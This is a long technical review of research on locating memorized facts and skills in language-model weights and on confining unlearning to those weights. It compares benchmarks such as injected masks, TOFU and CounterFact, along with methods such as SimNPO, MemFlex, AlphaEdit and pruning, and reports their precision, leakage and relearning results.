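When the researchers switched off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete had found in the larger Pythia model, the model got 57.7% of the passage's tokens wrong on average, or about 28 of 48. The two benchmarks ranked the five methods in the same order overall, which suggests that finding injected text and finding naturally memorized text require similar strengths. The lower rankings varied within INJ, though. In both Pythia models, Activations beat integrated gradients when the researchers had trained only 0.1% of the neurons.

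None of the methods erased the target passage without affecting others. The neurons they found for one passage also helped the model recite others. Either the methods include too many general-purpose neurons, or memorized passages depend on many of the same neurons. DEL can't distinguish these possibilities. Better localization would solve the first problem, but if the second explanation is correct, no choice of neurons would remove one passage without damaging others. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, a later comparison of removal strategies, found that most earlier ones, including Chang's, traded speed against effectiveness.

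### Invented people in random weights

Boglioni and colleagues applied the same principle to unlearning in July 2026. They used 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers, and split them into six groups. Each group got a mask, a list of the weights that training on its profiles could change. Each mask covered a random 5% of the individual weights in the attention and MLP layers, apart from the last two layers, and the masks didn't overlap.

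They then continued the pretraining of two open models, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The text included 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary material, 1.4 billion about the invented people and 2 billion of questions and answers about them. All the weights could change during training, except on text about a person, when only those in the mask for that person's group changed. Chang's injection did not include ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities. Finally, the researchers trained the last two layers to answer questions.

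The models kept almost all of their general abilities but learned fewer details than models trained without masks. With masks of 1% or 2%, neither model learned enough to be usable. A classifier trained to detect the masks from the finished weights did little better than guessing, so an unlearning method couldn't easily find the masks by looking for unusual weights.

For each type of personal detail, the forget set contained 100 people from three of the groups, and the retain set contained 100 people from the other three. The knowledge to remove was therefore stored in different weights from the knowledge to keep. The two sets also covered different types of detail, because some methods had performed poorly in early trials when both sets contained the same type.

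Boglioni and colleagues compared three existing methods with one that knew the answer:

- **SimNPO** trains the model against its answers on the forget set. It pushes hard while an answer is still likely and eases off once the model has forgotten it. It can change weights anywhere. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) ranked it first of eight unlearning methods, while noting limitations in the ranking procedure.
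- **MemFlex** uses gradients to find modules where the forget set and the retain set differ, and changes only those.
- **AlphaEdit** is the editor described earlier, here applied to removal.
- **OracleGrad** receives the true mask for the forget set and can change only the weights in it. It uses a simple procedure called Gradient Difference, which raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

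### Measuring precision

A precise method should change the weights in the forget mask more than the others. Boglioni and colleagues measured this with the ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of weights inside the mask that count as "changed" against the share outside it, as the threshold for counting a weight as changed falls. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random weight from inside the mask changed more than a random weight from outside.

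Suppose two weights inside the mask change by 0.9 and 0.4, and three outside it change by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an inside weight with an outside one. The inside weight changed more in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A method that ignored the mask would average 0.5, and a perfectly precise one would score 1.

The researchers scored each weight by how much unlearning changed it, by whether unlearning reversed the change that training had made, and by whether the weight changed more than it did when they applied the same method to a control model with no knowledge injected into the masked weights. They reported the highest AUC for each method, so each was judged by its most favorable score.

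### Forgetting, precision and leakage

The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The two recall columns give the share of correct-answer tokens that the model still predicted after unlearning.

| Method | Recall on forget set | Recall on retain set | AUC | Leakage after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | below 0.515 | large parts of the forget set |
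| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | below 0.515 | large parts of the forget set |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 | some of the forget set |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 | the least |

SimNPO removed much of the knowledge without concentrating on the weights that had learned it. The weight inside the mask had the higher score in 51.5% of pairs, barely better than chance. In the larger model, measured against the forget mask, SimNPO scored between 0.512 and 0.516 for the four types of detail, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored 0.500 for all four.

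To test for leakage, Boglioni and colleagues trained each unlearned model further on other invented people whose details it had memorized but who were in neither set. They then asked about each of the 100 people in the forget set 200 times, and counted a person as leaked if the right detail came up at least once. OracleGrad was the least vulnerable, followed by SimNPO, while MemFlex and AlphaEdit were far more vulnerable. They see this as a sign that precise changes erase knowledge while imprecise ones only hide it.

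The other types of detail support this less clearly. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, despite its near-chance precision. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, although it leaked heavily elsewhere. Low precision therefore doesn't always lead to leakage, at least under this attack. The larger model also leaked less than the smaller one throughout, but the researchers can't say whether it had forgotten more thoroughly or the attack was too weak for a model of that size.

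The same people's information often leaked under both SimNPO and OracleGrad. For driver's licence numbers, the two methods leaked information about exactly the same people in at least one of the models. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that some profiles are harder to forget, but the overlap is weak evidence for this because few people's information leaked under either method.

OracleGrad had a clearer advantage in preserving the model's general abilities. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on the MMLU exam by 25 to 31 points, whereas OracleGrad never lowered them by more than 1.5. This damage also makes the leakage results harder to interpret, because a badly damaged model may fail to reveal a phone number even if the number has not been erased.

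### Was it the location that helped?

OracleGrad's AUC is high because the researchers gave it the mask, so the high score isn't a finding about unlearning. Weights outside the mask couldn't change, and ties count as half, so an AUC of 0.915 implies that at least 17% of the weights inside the mask didn't change either. Removing the knowledge evidently didn't require changing every weight that had been free to learn it.

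It is more interesting that OracleGrad erased so much with so little damage, but there are several possible explanations. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in both its training objective and the weights it may change. Restricting changes to any small set of weights might limit the damage, whether or not those weights contain the knowledge. Gradient Difference might also suit these data better than SimNPO does. The published comparison can't rule out either explanation because it doesn't include Gradient Difference without a mask or with a random mask of the same size.

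The layout of the masks may matter even more. OracleGrad can change its weights by any amount because no retained profile was written into them. Suppose that Alice's email address depends on weights 1 to 3 and Bob's licence number on weights 4 to 6. Anyone who knows this can scramble the first three without affecting Bob's number. But if both details depend on weight 3, knowing the exact location no longer makes removal safe. Chang's results on naturally memorized passages look more like this second case. So the experiment shows what knowing the exact locations could achieve in a network where the memories are already separate, but not what it could achieve in an ordinary network.

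Some methods also can't match a scattered mask. For a batch of facts, AlphaEdit changes a weight matrix by multiplying a few columns by a few rows, so the change to each weight depends on its row and column. It can't follow a mask of individual weights chosen at random. Choosing a better layer wouldn't help, because each eligible layer contains about the same share of the mask. MemFlex has the same problem when it chooses modules. AlphaEdit's AUC of 0.500 is therefore almost no evidence of whether it would find knowledge that a model had stored without such a mask.

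The researchers didn't run causal tracing for AlphaEdit. They relied on earlier findings that early-to-middle layers work best and edited layers 4 to 8 in both models, although one has 16 layers and the other 32. Running tracing on these models might have helped AlphaEdit make them forget the email addresses, though it could hardly have raised the AUC. The results are a reason for caution about using standard layers for unlearning, but they don't test tracing. The experiment also didn't include Hard Concrete or Slimming, the methods that did best on INJ. SimNPO doesn't try to locate anything, so its low precision doesn't conflict with their success.

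Random masks may also be a poor model of natural storage. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes verbatim memories as spread over many triggers in the text and entangled with general language ability. The earlier studies it reviews differ on where these memories are. Two point to the lower layers, while a third reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest ones. None of these findings resembles the even scatter of a random mask. The failure of the 1% and 2% masks also suggests that an arbitrary set of weights is poorly suited to storing knowledge, though a small set selected during training might work better.

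Still, of these approaches, only injection lets an experimenter say that a method has missed the right weights. Injection also doesn't require those weights to be scattered. In early trials, masks made of whole neurons and attention heads let the models memorize about as much as masks of single weights. Boglioni and colleagues chose single weights because that design makes no assumptions about the architecture.

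### What a better test would vary

The most useful addition would be to run the same unlearning procedure, with the same limits on the size of the changes, on several supports:

- the true mask,
- a random mask of the same size,
- masks that are partly right, for example with half of the true weights replaced by others,
- all the weights.

If location matters, a more accurate mask should make forgetting more lasting. The benefit comes from changing few weights if the random mask does as well as the true one. A related experiment from September 2026 separates the place where knowledge is stored from the best place to intervene.

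The overlap between forget and retain masks should vary too, from none to complete, to show how quickly a perfect map becomes less useful as memories share more weights. Masks could also take different shapes, such as whole neurons, a few adjacent layers or only the upper half of the network, so that each localization method is tested on some layouts it could find. The forget and retain sets should include the same type of detail, since someone who asks for their email address to be removed doesn't expect everyone else's to disappear. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers avoid natural storage by confining sensitive data to chosen weights whenever they train a real model.

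The relearning test needs to be harder. Boglioni and colleagues reused their question-answering setup, which trains only the last two layers. Whatever leaked must have survived in the earlier layers, so a leak is good evidence that the knowledge was still there. Finding no leak is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because an attacker with access to the weights could train every layer, or train on part of the forget set. The test should also run the same attack on a model that never saw the profiles, because email addresses were among the more predictable details in the experiment, and in 200 attempts a model might guess some that it had never learned.

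## Does unlearning work better when confined to the located weights?

Boglioni and colleagues didn't compare the true storage site with a random mask of the same size. Other researchers have compared located weights with random ones, mostly in models whose storage sites nobody knows.

Localized unlearning is ordinary unlearning with a restricted support. At each training step, every weight changes according to

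new weight = old weight − m × step size × update

where m is 1 for weights in the support and 0 for the rest. The data and the training objective stay the same. Many of the experiments use negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of each answer in the forget set compared with the original model. SimNPO is a simpler version that doesn't need this comparison.

The most important control is to confine unlearning to a random set of weights of the same size as the located set. Both approaches freeze the other weights, which may protect other knowledge, but the random set doesn't target the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge.

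### How methods choose the support

*SIMU* (2025) notes that most earlier localized methods were tried on models like BERT, which fill in blanks, and that few researchers had checked whether those methods transfer to models that generate text. Newer methods for text generators differ in how they choose which weights to update.

As Lee and colleagues describe it, MemFlex replaces the answers in the forget set with random ones and computes a gradient, or how each part of the network would have to change to produce those answers. It does the same for the retain set, then picks the parts where the forget gradient is large and points in a different direction from the retain gradient.

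WAGLE scores each weight by attribution. It multiplies the weight by its gradient to estimate the effect of setting that weight to zero, then corrects the estimate for likely interference with the retain set.

*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from circuits, the subnetworks of components that a model needs for a task. It extracts one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, and works out which components can replace each other. Suppose the model can give an unwanted answer if either A or B works, but needs both B and C for a skill worth keeping. A and B must both be disabled to remove the answer, but B and C must be preserved to keep the skill. So A is safe to change, C should stay as it is, and B is in conflict. CLUE uses a logic solver to sort components into these groups. It first trains components like A only to forget, then trains components like B to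 forget and retain at once.

The fourth approach uses what researchers already know about how models recall facts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024; ICML 2025) made the strongest case that the choice of location matters.

### Removing facts where the model looks them up

Guo and colleagues started from the two-stage account of recall, in which MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject and later components extract the one needed to answer the prompt. They suspected that causal tracing tends to pick out components from the extraction stage because it scores components by their effect on the output. Disabling extraction would leave the fact in the residual stream, and a differently worded question might still elicit it.

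They tested this in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. One dataset linked 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read the athlete's sport from each layer and chose the layers over which the probes' accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2–7 in Gemma 7B and 2–8 in the other two models.

CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so they used path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another. They first found the attention heads and MLP layers that directly influence the final scores, then the MLP layers with the most influence through those components, called the lookup layers. Causal tracing selected different weights, which for one set of 16 CounterFact facts included only 36% of the weights in the lookup layers.

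In one experiment, they tried to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Support | Basketball players, original prompt | Other athletes, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching, a faster approximation of tracing | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
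| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| All weights | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

When unlearning was confined to the weights found by either tracing method, it mostly suppressed the answer to one form of the question. Confining it to the lookup layers worked far better on multiple choice, but unlearning with all the weights did nearly as well. The task also has a shortcut, because a model that never answers "basketball" forgets everything in the forget set without getting any other athlete wrong. This may be why two of the sets of weights scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four sports.

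Guo and colleagues avoided this shortcut in a second task, where they changed the sport the model associates with each of 16 or 64 athletes drawn from all three sports. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other localization methods by more than 40%. On CounterFact, too, editing the lookup layers gave better multiple-choice results than editing any other set of weights tested, including random ones.

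The relearning test gave weaker support. The researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and adds to each matrix the product of two small trainable ones. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits chosen by tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. But Guo and colleagues describe random and unrestricted edits as "competitive" with edits to the lookup layers on this test. The gap is therefore stronger evidence that tracing chose a poor place to edit than that the lookup layers were the only good one. On CounterFact, the models relearned no more than 7% after any of the edits, so the test was too weak to tell the edits apart.

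The random supports had as many weights as the located ones, but the comparison still wasn't entirely fair because the best learning rate depended heavily on the support. For the same model and task, it could differ fivefold between tracing and the lookup layers. Guo and colleagues tuned the rate for those two supports and for unrestricted editing, then reused those rates for the other supports. Random components got the rate tuned for tracing, which may be why editing them caused almost no forgetting in the basketball experiment. A second control, made of random MLP layers, got the rate tuned for the lookup layers.

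In another experiment, which doesn't depend on learning rates in the same way, Guo and colleagues switched off individual weights inside each support instead of training them, and compared the supports with equal numbers of weights off. The effect of switching off weights in the lookup layers still carried over best to multiple-choice questions, but they found no significant advantage on CounterFact's rewordings or neighbours.

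### How much does a random support achieve?

Restricting unlearning to the located weights can preserve more general ability, as the results for CLUE show. In one experiment, its developers removed knowledge about cyberattacks from a 7-billion-parameter model while training it to keep its skill at resolving pronouns, then averaged its accuracy on seven unrelated tests. The original model scored 62.4%. Unrestricted training with the same type of forgetting objective reduced this to 36.8%, while the localized methods kept between 38.2% (PCGU, which uses gradients) and 45.8% (CLUE). Guessing would score roughly a third on these tests, so even CLUE lost more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

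These supports were also large. CLUE changed 58% of the weights, and WAGLE changed 90%. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since WAGLE kept more ability than a method that changed 76%. But the listed comparisons don't include a random support, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from finding the right weights.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose team included all four of CLUE's developers, later added this control. The team removed knowledge about hazardous biology from a model while training it to keep answering elementary science questions. The unlearned model got 68.5% of the biology questions wrong when training was unrestricted, 71.6% when it was confined to random components and 73.6% when it was confined to located ones. More than half of the gain therefore came from restricting training to a subset of components, even a random one. Accuracy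 on the science questions was highest after unrestricted training, at 46.7%, compared with 44.1% for random components and 45.7% for located ones.

Lee and colleagues found no such advantage for located weights. They made LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors. They used each localization method to select 10% of the MLP neurons, then let NPO change only the outgoing weights of those neurons.

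Unlearning methods are hard to compare because some make the model forget more while others let it retain more. Lee and colleagues therefore moved each model's weights from their original values to their unlearned ones in small steps, and measured forgetting and retention at each step. Their main measure, extraction strength, depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest. If it must be given the first 3 tokens of a 10-token answer, the extraction strength is 0.7. They plotted retention against forgetting, and a larger area under the curve means a better trade-off. They also measured forgetting at the point where the model still had 95% of its original utility. Scores on this second measure are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

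| Support | LLaMA, area | LLaMA, forgetting at 95% utility | OLMo, area | OLMo, forgetting at 95% utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random supports did best in every column, though some differences in area are tiny. MemFlex normally chooses modules and WAGLE chooses individual weights, so adapting them to neurons may have put them at a disadvantage. But when Lee and colleagues ran WAGLE in its original form, with 80% of all weights in the support, a random 80% still did slightly better on area (0.536 against 0.532) and clearly better at 95% utility. In two further variations, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random choice but again did worse at 95% utility.

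In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, a September 2026 preprint, Qian, Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten ways of choosing neurons. On their version of TOFU, choosing neurons at random beat seven of the nine other methods under both NPO and SimNPO. But on LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues' benchmark of invented people, random choice came ninth of ten under NPO and last under SimNPO.

The LACUNA result may not be evidence for localization, because choosing whole neurons could not recover that benchmark's scattered masks. The methods may have done well by finding neurons that are active on the forget set, where changes have the most effect. The ranking also depended on the objective. A method based on causal effects came first under NPO and eighth under SimNPO, although the stored knowledge was the same.

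### Unlearning in the wrong place

Localization methods may perform poorly because they miss the right weights. Lee and colleagues tested this by choosing which weights would store the forget set. They first trained a model on the retain set, then picked a random 10% of the neurons and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights on the forget set. They then ran unlearning either on the same neurons or on another random 10% whose outgoing weights had stayed fixed while the model learned the forget set.

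They tried four unlearning objectives on two models, with five random seeds each. Unlearning worked better with the true neurons in nine of the 16 comparisons and with the wrong ones in seven. No difference was statistically significant (all p-values were above 0.3). For NPO in LLaMA, for example, the area was 0.619 with the true neurons and 0.625 with the wrong ones.

Lee and colleagues then considered whether the objectives were too indirect, since they depend only on the model's final output. They replaced these objectives with one that makes each MLP layer's output match that of the model trained only on the retain set. The wrong neurons could reproduce those outputs about as well as the true ones.

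The invented Space Needle network shows how this can happen. Neurons B and C together add 4 points to "Seattle". Suppose unlearning is allowed to change only the outgoing weights of neuron A, which is also active for the Space Needle but has no effect on the answer. Giving A a weight of −4 towards "Seattle" cancels B and C. The network then behaves as if it had never learned the fact, although the weights of B and C have not changed.

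In Lee's experiment, too, when unlearning is confined to the wrong neurons, the weights that learned the forget set are frozen, so they must still hold what they learned. The weights being trained can only counteract it. This scored as well as unlearning in the true neurons, so the measures evidently don't distinguish cancelling knowledge from removing it. The experiment is strong evidence that location matters little for suppressing answers, but it doesn't show that both kinds of unlearning would last equally well in a relearning test.

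Some evidence suggests that the weights where knowledge is stored matter for removing it. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified MLP weight vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Disabling the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. But as Guo and colleagues point out, Hong's team found no unlearning method that could remove this residual knowledge unless the target vectors were specified.

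### When one route almost always wins

Qian and colleagues tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps in choosing where to intervene. They taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts through two routes, the model's own weights and added LoRA matrices. A localization score identified the route with an AUROC (the measure Boglioni and colleagues used for precision) of 0.981. Qian and colleagues then used NPO to unlearn 36 facts through each route, training about 6 million weights in each case.

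LoRA gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts. The storage route matched the better unlearning route for only 17 of them, or 47%. This looks as if storage and the best intervention were unrelated, but the number follows almost entirely from LoRA's success. If each route stored half of the facts, which the design suggests, the results must break down like this:

| Where the fact was stored | Facts | LoRA was better | Storage route was better |
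|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA matrices | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Model's own weights | 18 | 18 | 0 |

When one route nearly always wins, the agreement is close to the share of facts stored there. If LoRA had stored 30 of the 36 facts and still won almost every time, the agreement would have been over 80%, even though the map was no more useful. The experiment shows that the rule "unlearn where the fact is stored" can fail badly, since "always use LoRA" would have been right 35 of 36 times. But LoRA and direct training also differ in how they change a model, so LoRA may have won for reasons unrelated to location. We can't tell from this result whether changing the model's own weights that store a fact works better than changing its other weights.

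Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of changing them. For each group of weights, their Intervention Score estimates what a small unlearning step in that group would do:

score = (predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / (size of unrelated changes + a small constant)

The damage is the larger of two estimates, one for the retain set and one for other behaviour to protect, and counts as zero if both are negative. Suppose one group has predicted forgetting of 0.8, damage of 0.3 and unrelated changes of 0.5. Ignoring the small constant, it scores 1.0. A second group with values of 0.5, 0 and 0.2 scores 2.5, so it ranks higher even though it would produce less forgetting. Because the estimates use the actual unlearning update, the chosen support changes with the objective. On TOFU, the supports for NPO and SimNPO had only about a quarter of their groups in common.

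The score's record is mixed. With a later adjustment to the support, it beat the alternatives in 19 of 20 comparisons on TOFU, but its lead over random choice was only 0.005 under NPO and 0.007 under SimNPO, compared with 0.136 and 0.298 over WAGLE. Qian and colleagues caution that these margins combine results from separate evaluations. Combining them doesn't change the order of the ten other methods, because the adjustment added the same amount to every margin under a given objective. On LACUNA, their method won all six comparisons under NPO and SimNPO. With a third objective, Gradient Difference, five methods with fixed supports had higher averages, and the ranking depended on the type of personal detail and on the random seed. Qian and colleagues stress that localization may still be informative, but their results show that it is insufficient for choosing a support.

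### Maps that go out of date

A correct map may also become wrong during unlearning, because training changes the network. Chen and colleagues tracked circuits in Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3 8B during ordinary fine-tuning and measured how much each connection's influence changed. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLP layers, even for tasks the model had already mastered.

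They then trained either all the components, 800 that their circuit method had located, or 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. On an arithmetic task, training the located components worked better than training all of them, but no better than training the random ones. The researchers suggest that locating components before training misses some that would have become important during it, and that freezing these limits what training can achieve.

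Two further results fit this explanation. Located components beat random ones when the researchers enlarged the circuit, which presumably added some of the missing components. They also did well when the map came from a copy of the model that had already gone through unrestricted training. That isn't a practical shortcut, because making the map requires the training it is meant to guide.

Chen and colleagues think localization has looked effective in unlearning because factual knowledge depends mainly on MLP layers, where the map stays accurate for longer. Their experiments support this only weakly. Confining unlearning to located components rather than random ones increased forgetting by 2 percentage points for biology, and by 0.3 points for a pattern-copying skill that depends on attention.

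Qian and colleagues tested more directly whether updating the set of chosen neurons helps. Late in unlearning, their method tries exchanging up to 10% of these neurons for others and keeps the change if the final result improves. On LACUNA, even the best available exchange would have improved the average score by less than 1%. Keeping an outdated set therefore made little difference in those runs, though larger or earlier exchanges might have helped more.

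### Why the studies disagree

Guo and colleagues compared stages of recall, while Lee and colleagues compared two random sets of neurons spread over the whole network. Suppose early layers write "basketball" into the stream at an athlete's name, one later route uses it to complete sentences, and another uses it to answer multiple-choice questions. Disabling the first route leaves the second intact. Changing the lookup in the early layers affects both routes, but so does any other early change that cancels "basketball" before either route uses it. Lee's wrong neurons would have included many in early layers, so changing them could have had this effect. Both results could then be right, and the stage of processing could matter more than the exact weights.

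The two studies also used different tests. Guo and colleagues found the clearest advantage for the lookup layers when they changed the format of the question, whereas Lee mainly measured how well a model reproduces the answers it was trained on. If Guo and colleagues had used only the original prompts, they would also have found little difference, because nearly all the supports passed that test.

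How the models learned the facts may also matter. Guo's models had learned about athletes during pretraining, while Lee's had learned about invented authors in a short extra round of training that changed only scattered neurons. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to models that learned with all their weights. They chose 10% partly because a set of neurons that size learned about as well as the whole network.

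A direct test would compare the lookup layers with random neurons from the same early layers and with random neurons from later ones, tuning the learning rate separately for each. If the stage is what matters, the two early sets should do about equally well on multiple-choice questions, and the late set should do worse. A relearning test might still show a difference between the two early sets, because only one contains the weights that store the fact. In existing relearning tests, however, the results for random sets are close to those for the located weights.

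## Can a skill or capability be located and removed?

Sometimes a developer wants a model to lose a whole ability, such as writing malicious code, and not just particular facts. An ability is harder to define than a fact. A fact has a subject, which gives an editor a token at which to intervene, and an object, which gives a tester an answer to look for. Writing code has neither, and a model can do it in response to countless different prompts, so experimenters have to represent the ability with a dataset, such as a collection of programs. They then remove whatever the model uses to do well on that dataset. This may include abilities the developer wants to keep, such as arithmetic, logic and English, because programs contain these too.

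### Neurons that predict the answer

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for skills in the MLP neurons of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT from 2019. They used seven classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each task they applied prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains only a few artificial tokens placed before the text. They recorded every neuron's activation at those tokens and took its average over the training examples as a baseline. A neuron counts as predicting "positive" whenever its activation is above its baseline, and its score is

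predictivity = max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

The maximum is used because a neuron that is reliably low for positive reviews is as informative as one that is reliably high. Suppose a neuron is above its baseline for one of five positive reviews and all five negative ones. Its accuracy is 0.1, so its predictivity is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the best single neuron had a predictivity of 91.6%, almost equal to the whole prompt-tuned model's accuracy of 91.8%. Picking the best of about 37,000 neurons always inflates the score, but the top neurons in a network with random weights reached only 52.8%. On a harder task, classifying tweets with three possible labels, a classifier that used only the top neurons got 56.0% right, compared with 70.0% for the model.

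A neuron whose activation predicts the answer may only reflect a result that many other parts of the model computed. To test whether such neurons affect the answer, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the neurons' activations. Disturbing the top-ranked neurons lowered accuracy much more than disturbing random ones, and neurons that ranked highly for one sentiment task also mattered for the others. The top-ranked neurons therefore influence the answer, but the experiment changed no weights, so the skill returns when the noise stops.

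The method also worked without any tuning, though less well. With a hand-written prompt, the top neurons predicted 83.3% of the SST-2 labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining most likely produced the skill neurons and that prompt tuning only made them easier to see. They tested only RoBERTa-base, and only on English classification tasks.

### What fine-tuning adds

Finding a skill is easier when the experimenter has a copy of the model from before it learned the task. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 tasks and then looked for the smallest set of changes that would carry each one. They call the procedure grafting. Each weight in the grafted model is

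grafted weight = m × fine-tuned weight + (1 − m) × pretrained weight

where m is 1 inside a chosen region and 0 outside it. An optimizer searches for a small region that keeps the grafted model's error on the task low.

Regions of at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500 numbers, kept over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy when the models had plenty of training data. This measure slightly overstates the result because it includes accuracy that guessing would achieve. On QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%. Guessing would score 50%, so the graft still kept about 91% of the improvement over guessing. Choosing the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning worked much worse at this size, so a large change is not a reliable sign that a weight matters for the task.

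In a model fine-tuned on eight tasks at once, the regions for different tasks barely overlapped. Grafting one region helped with its own task and a few similar ones.

How compact a skill looks depends on the training method as well as the task. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used plain stochastic gradient descent. When they instead fine-tuned on one task with AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, they found no small region that worked well unless they penalized the total change in the weights. When they used AdamW to train on several tasks at once, they found compact regions without the penalty.

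Grafting tests whether a region is sufficient for the skill. To find out whether the region is necessary, which matters for removing the skill, a developer would have to reset it to its pretrained values and leave every other fine-tuned weight in place. If those other weights carry a second version of the skill, the skill will survive the reset. Panigrahi and colleagues mention unlearning only as a possible application.

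Their result also provides little evidence about skills learned in pretraining. Fewer than 8,500 weights can hardly contain everything a model needs to understand a film review, and Wang's untuned neurons suggest that most of the ability was already there. The graft probably enables the model to apply that ability to the task. If so, deleting the graft would leave the underlying ability intact, and the skill would be easy to restore. When Panigrahi and colleagues reset the region for SST-2 and retrained only those weights, the model got back to 92.2%, compared with 92.3% after full fine-tuning. For an ability built during pretraining, there is no earlier copy of the model that lacks only that ability.

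### Pruning neurons by domain

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove an ability that models had acquired in pretraining, by switching off the neurons most specific to it. They scored each neuron by

score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + a small constant)

A neuron's importance is usually the average size of its activation. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores about 3, while one that averages 0.9 on both scores about 1. The method prunes the first neuron before the second, although the second is more active on code. Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after every step, in case other neurons had taken over.

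In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, a 2022 model, reducing next-token accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. When the loss on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by only about 35%. Accuracy on code declined gradually. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, as one would expect if similar skills share neurons.

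The best type of neuron to prune also differed between models. In a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the largest gap between the loss on code and the loss on general text was 59.6 points for MLP neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. In a Pythia model of similar size, the gaps were 46.2 and 46.6. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout, which was used to train OPT but not Pythia, makes neurons more specialized. This is a guess, since the models also differ in other ways.

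Pruning can also target neurons associated with toxic comments. Removing 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 reduced the share of toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero, while the MMLU score fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. The toxicity figures measure how often the model produces toxic text, and a determined user might still be able to elicit some.

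In the code experiment, Pochinkov and Schoots similarly leave open whether a pruned model predicts code badly because it has lost the principles of programming or because it can no longer handle the format of a source file. They expected pruning to erase behaviour more thoroughly than other methods, but they ran no relearning test because of the cost of retraining.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, a preprint from April 2026, tested whether capabilities share parts by pruning individual weights and comparing the sets that mattered most for different capabilities, such as producing harmful text, explaining why it is harmful and refusing to write it. The overlap between any two sets, measured as the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, was below 0.033. Two sets of 1,000 weights could therefore have at most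 63 in common.

Little overlap between the small sets of weights for two capabilities is still poor evidence that a developer can remove one capability and keep the other. A weight that narrowly misses the cut-off for a set may still matter, and one capability may depend on the output of another. In Llama-8B-Instruct, the weights for detecting harmful content could not be pruned selectively without wrecking the model.

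### Recitation, arithmetic and logic

All the methods above need examples of the skill. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the weights used to recite memorized text from those used more generally, without specifying which text to forget. They used the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the model's prediction error rises as the weights move from their trained values in a given direction.

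For a single memorized passage, some directions are very sharp, because a small change to the weights along them spoils an exact recitation. But each passage has its own sharp directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 20 for a single passage and 0 for 99 others, while another direction, which all 100 texts use, has a curvature of 1 for each. Averaged over the texts, the first has a curvature of 0.2 and the second a curvature of 1. Directions used for memorization therefore look flat on average, and Merullo and colleagues removed the flat ones.

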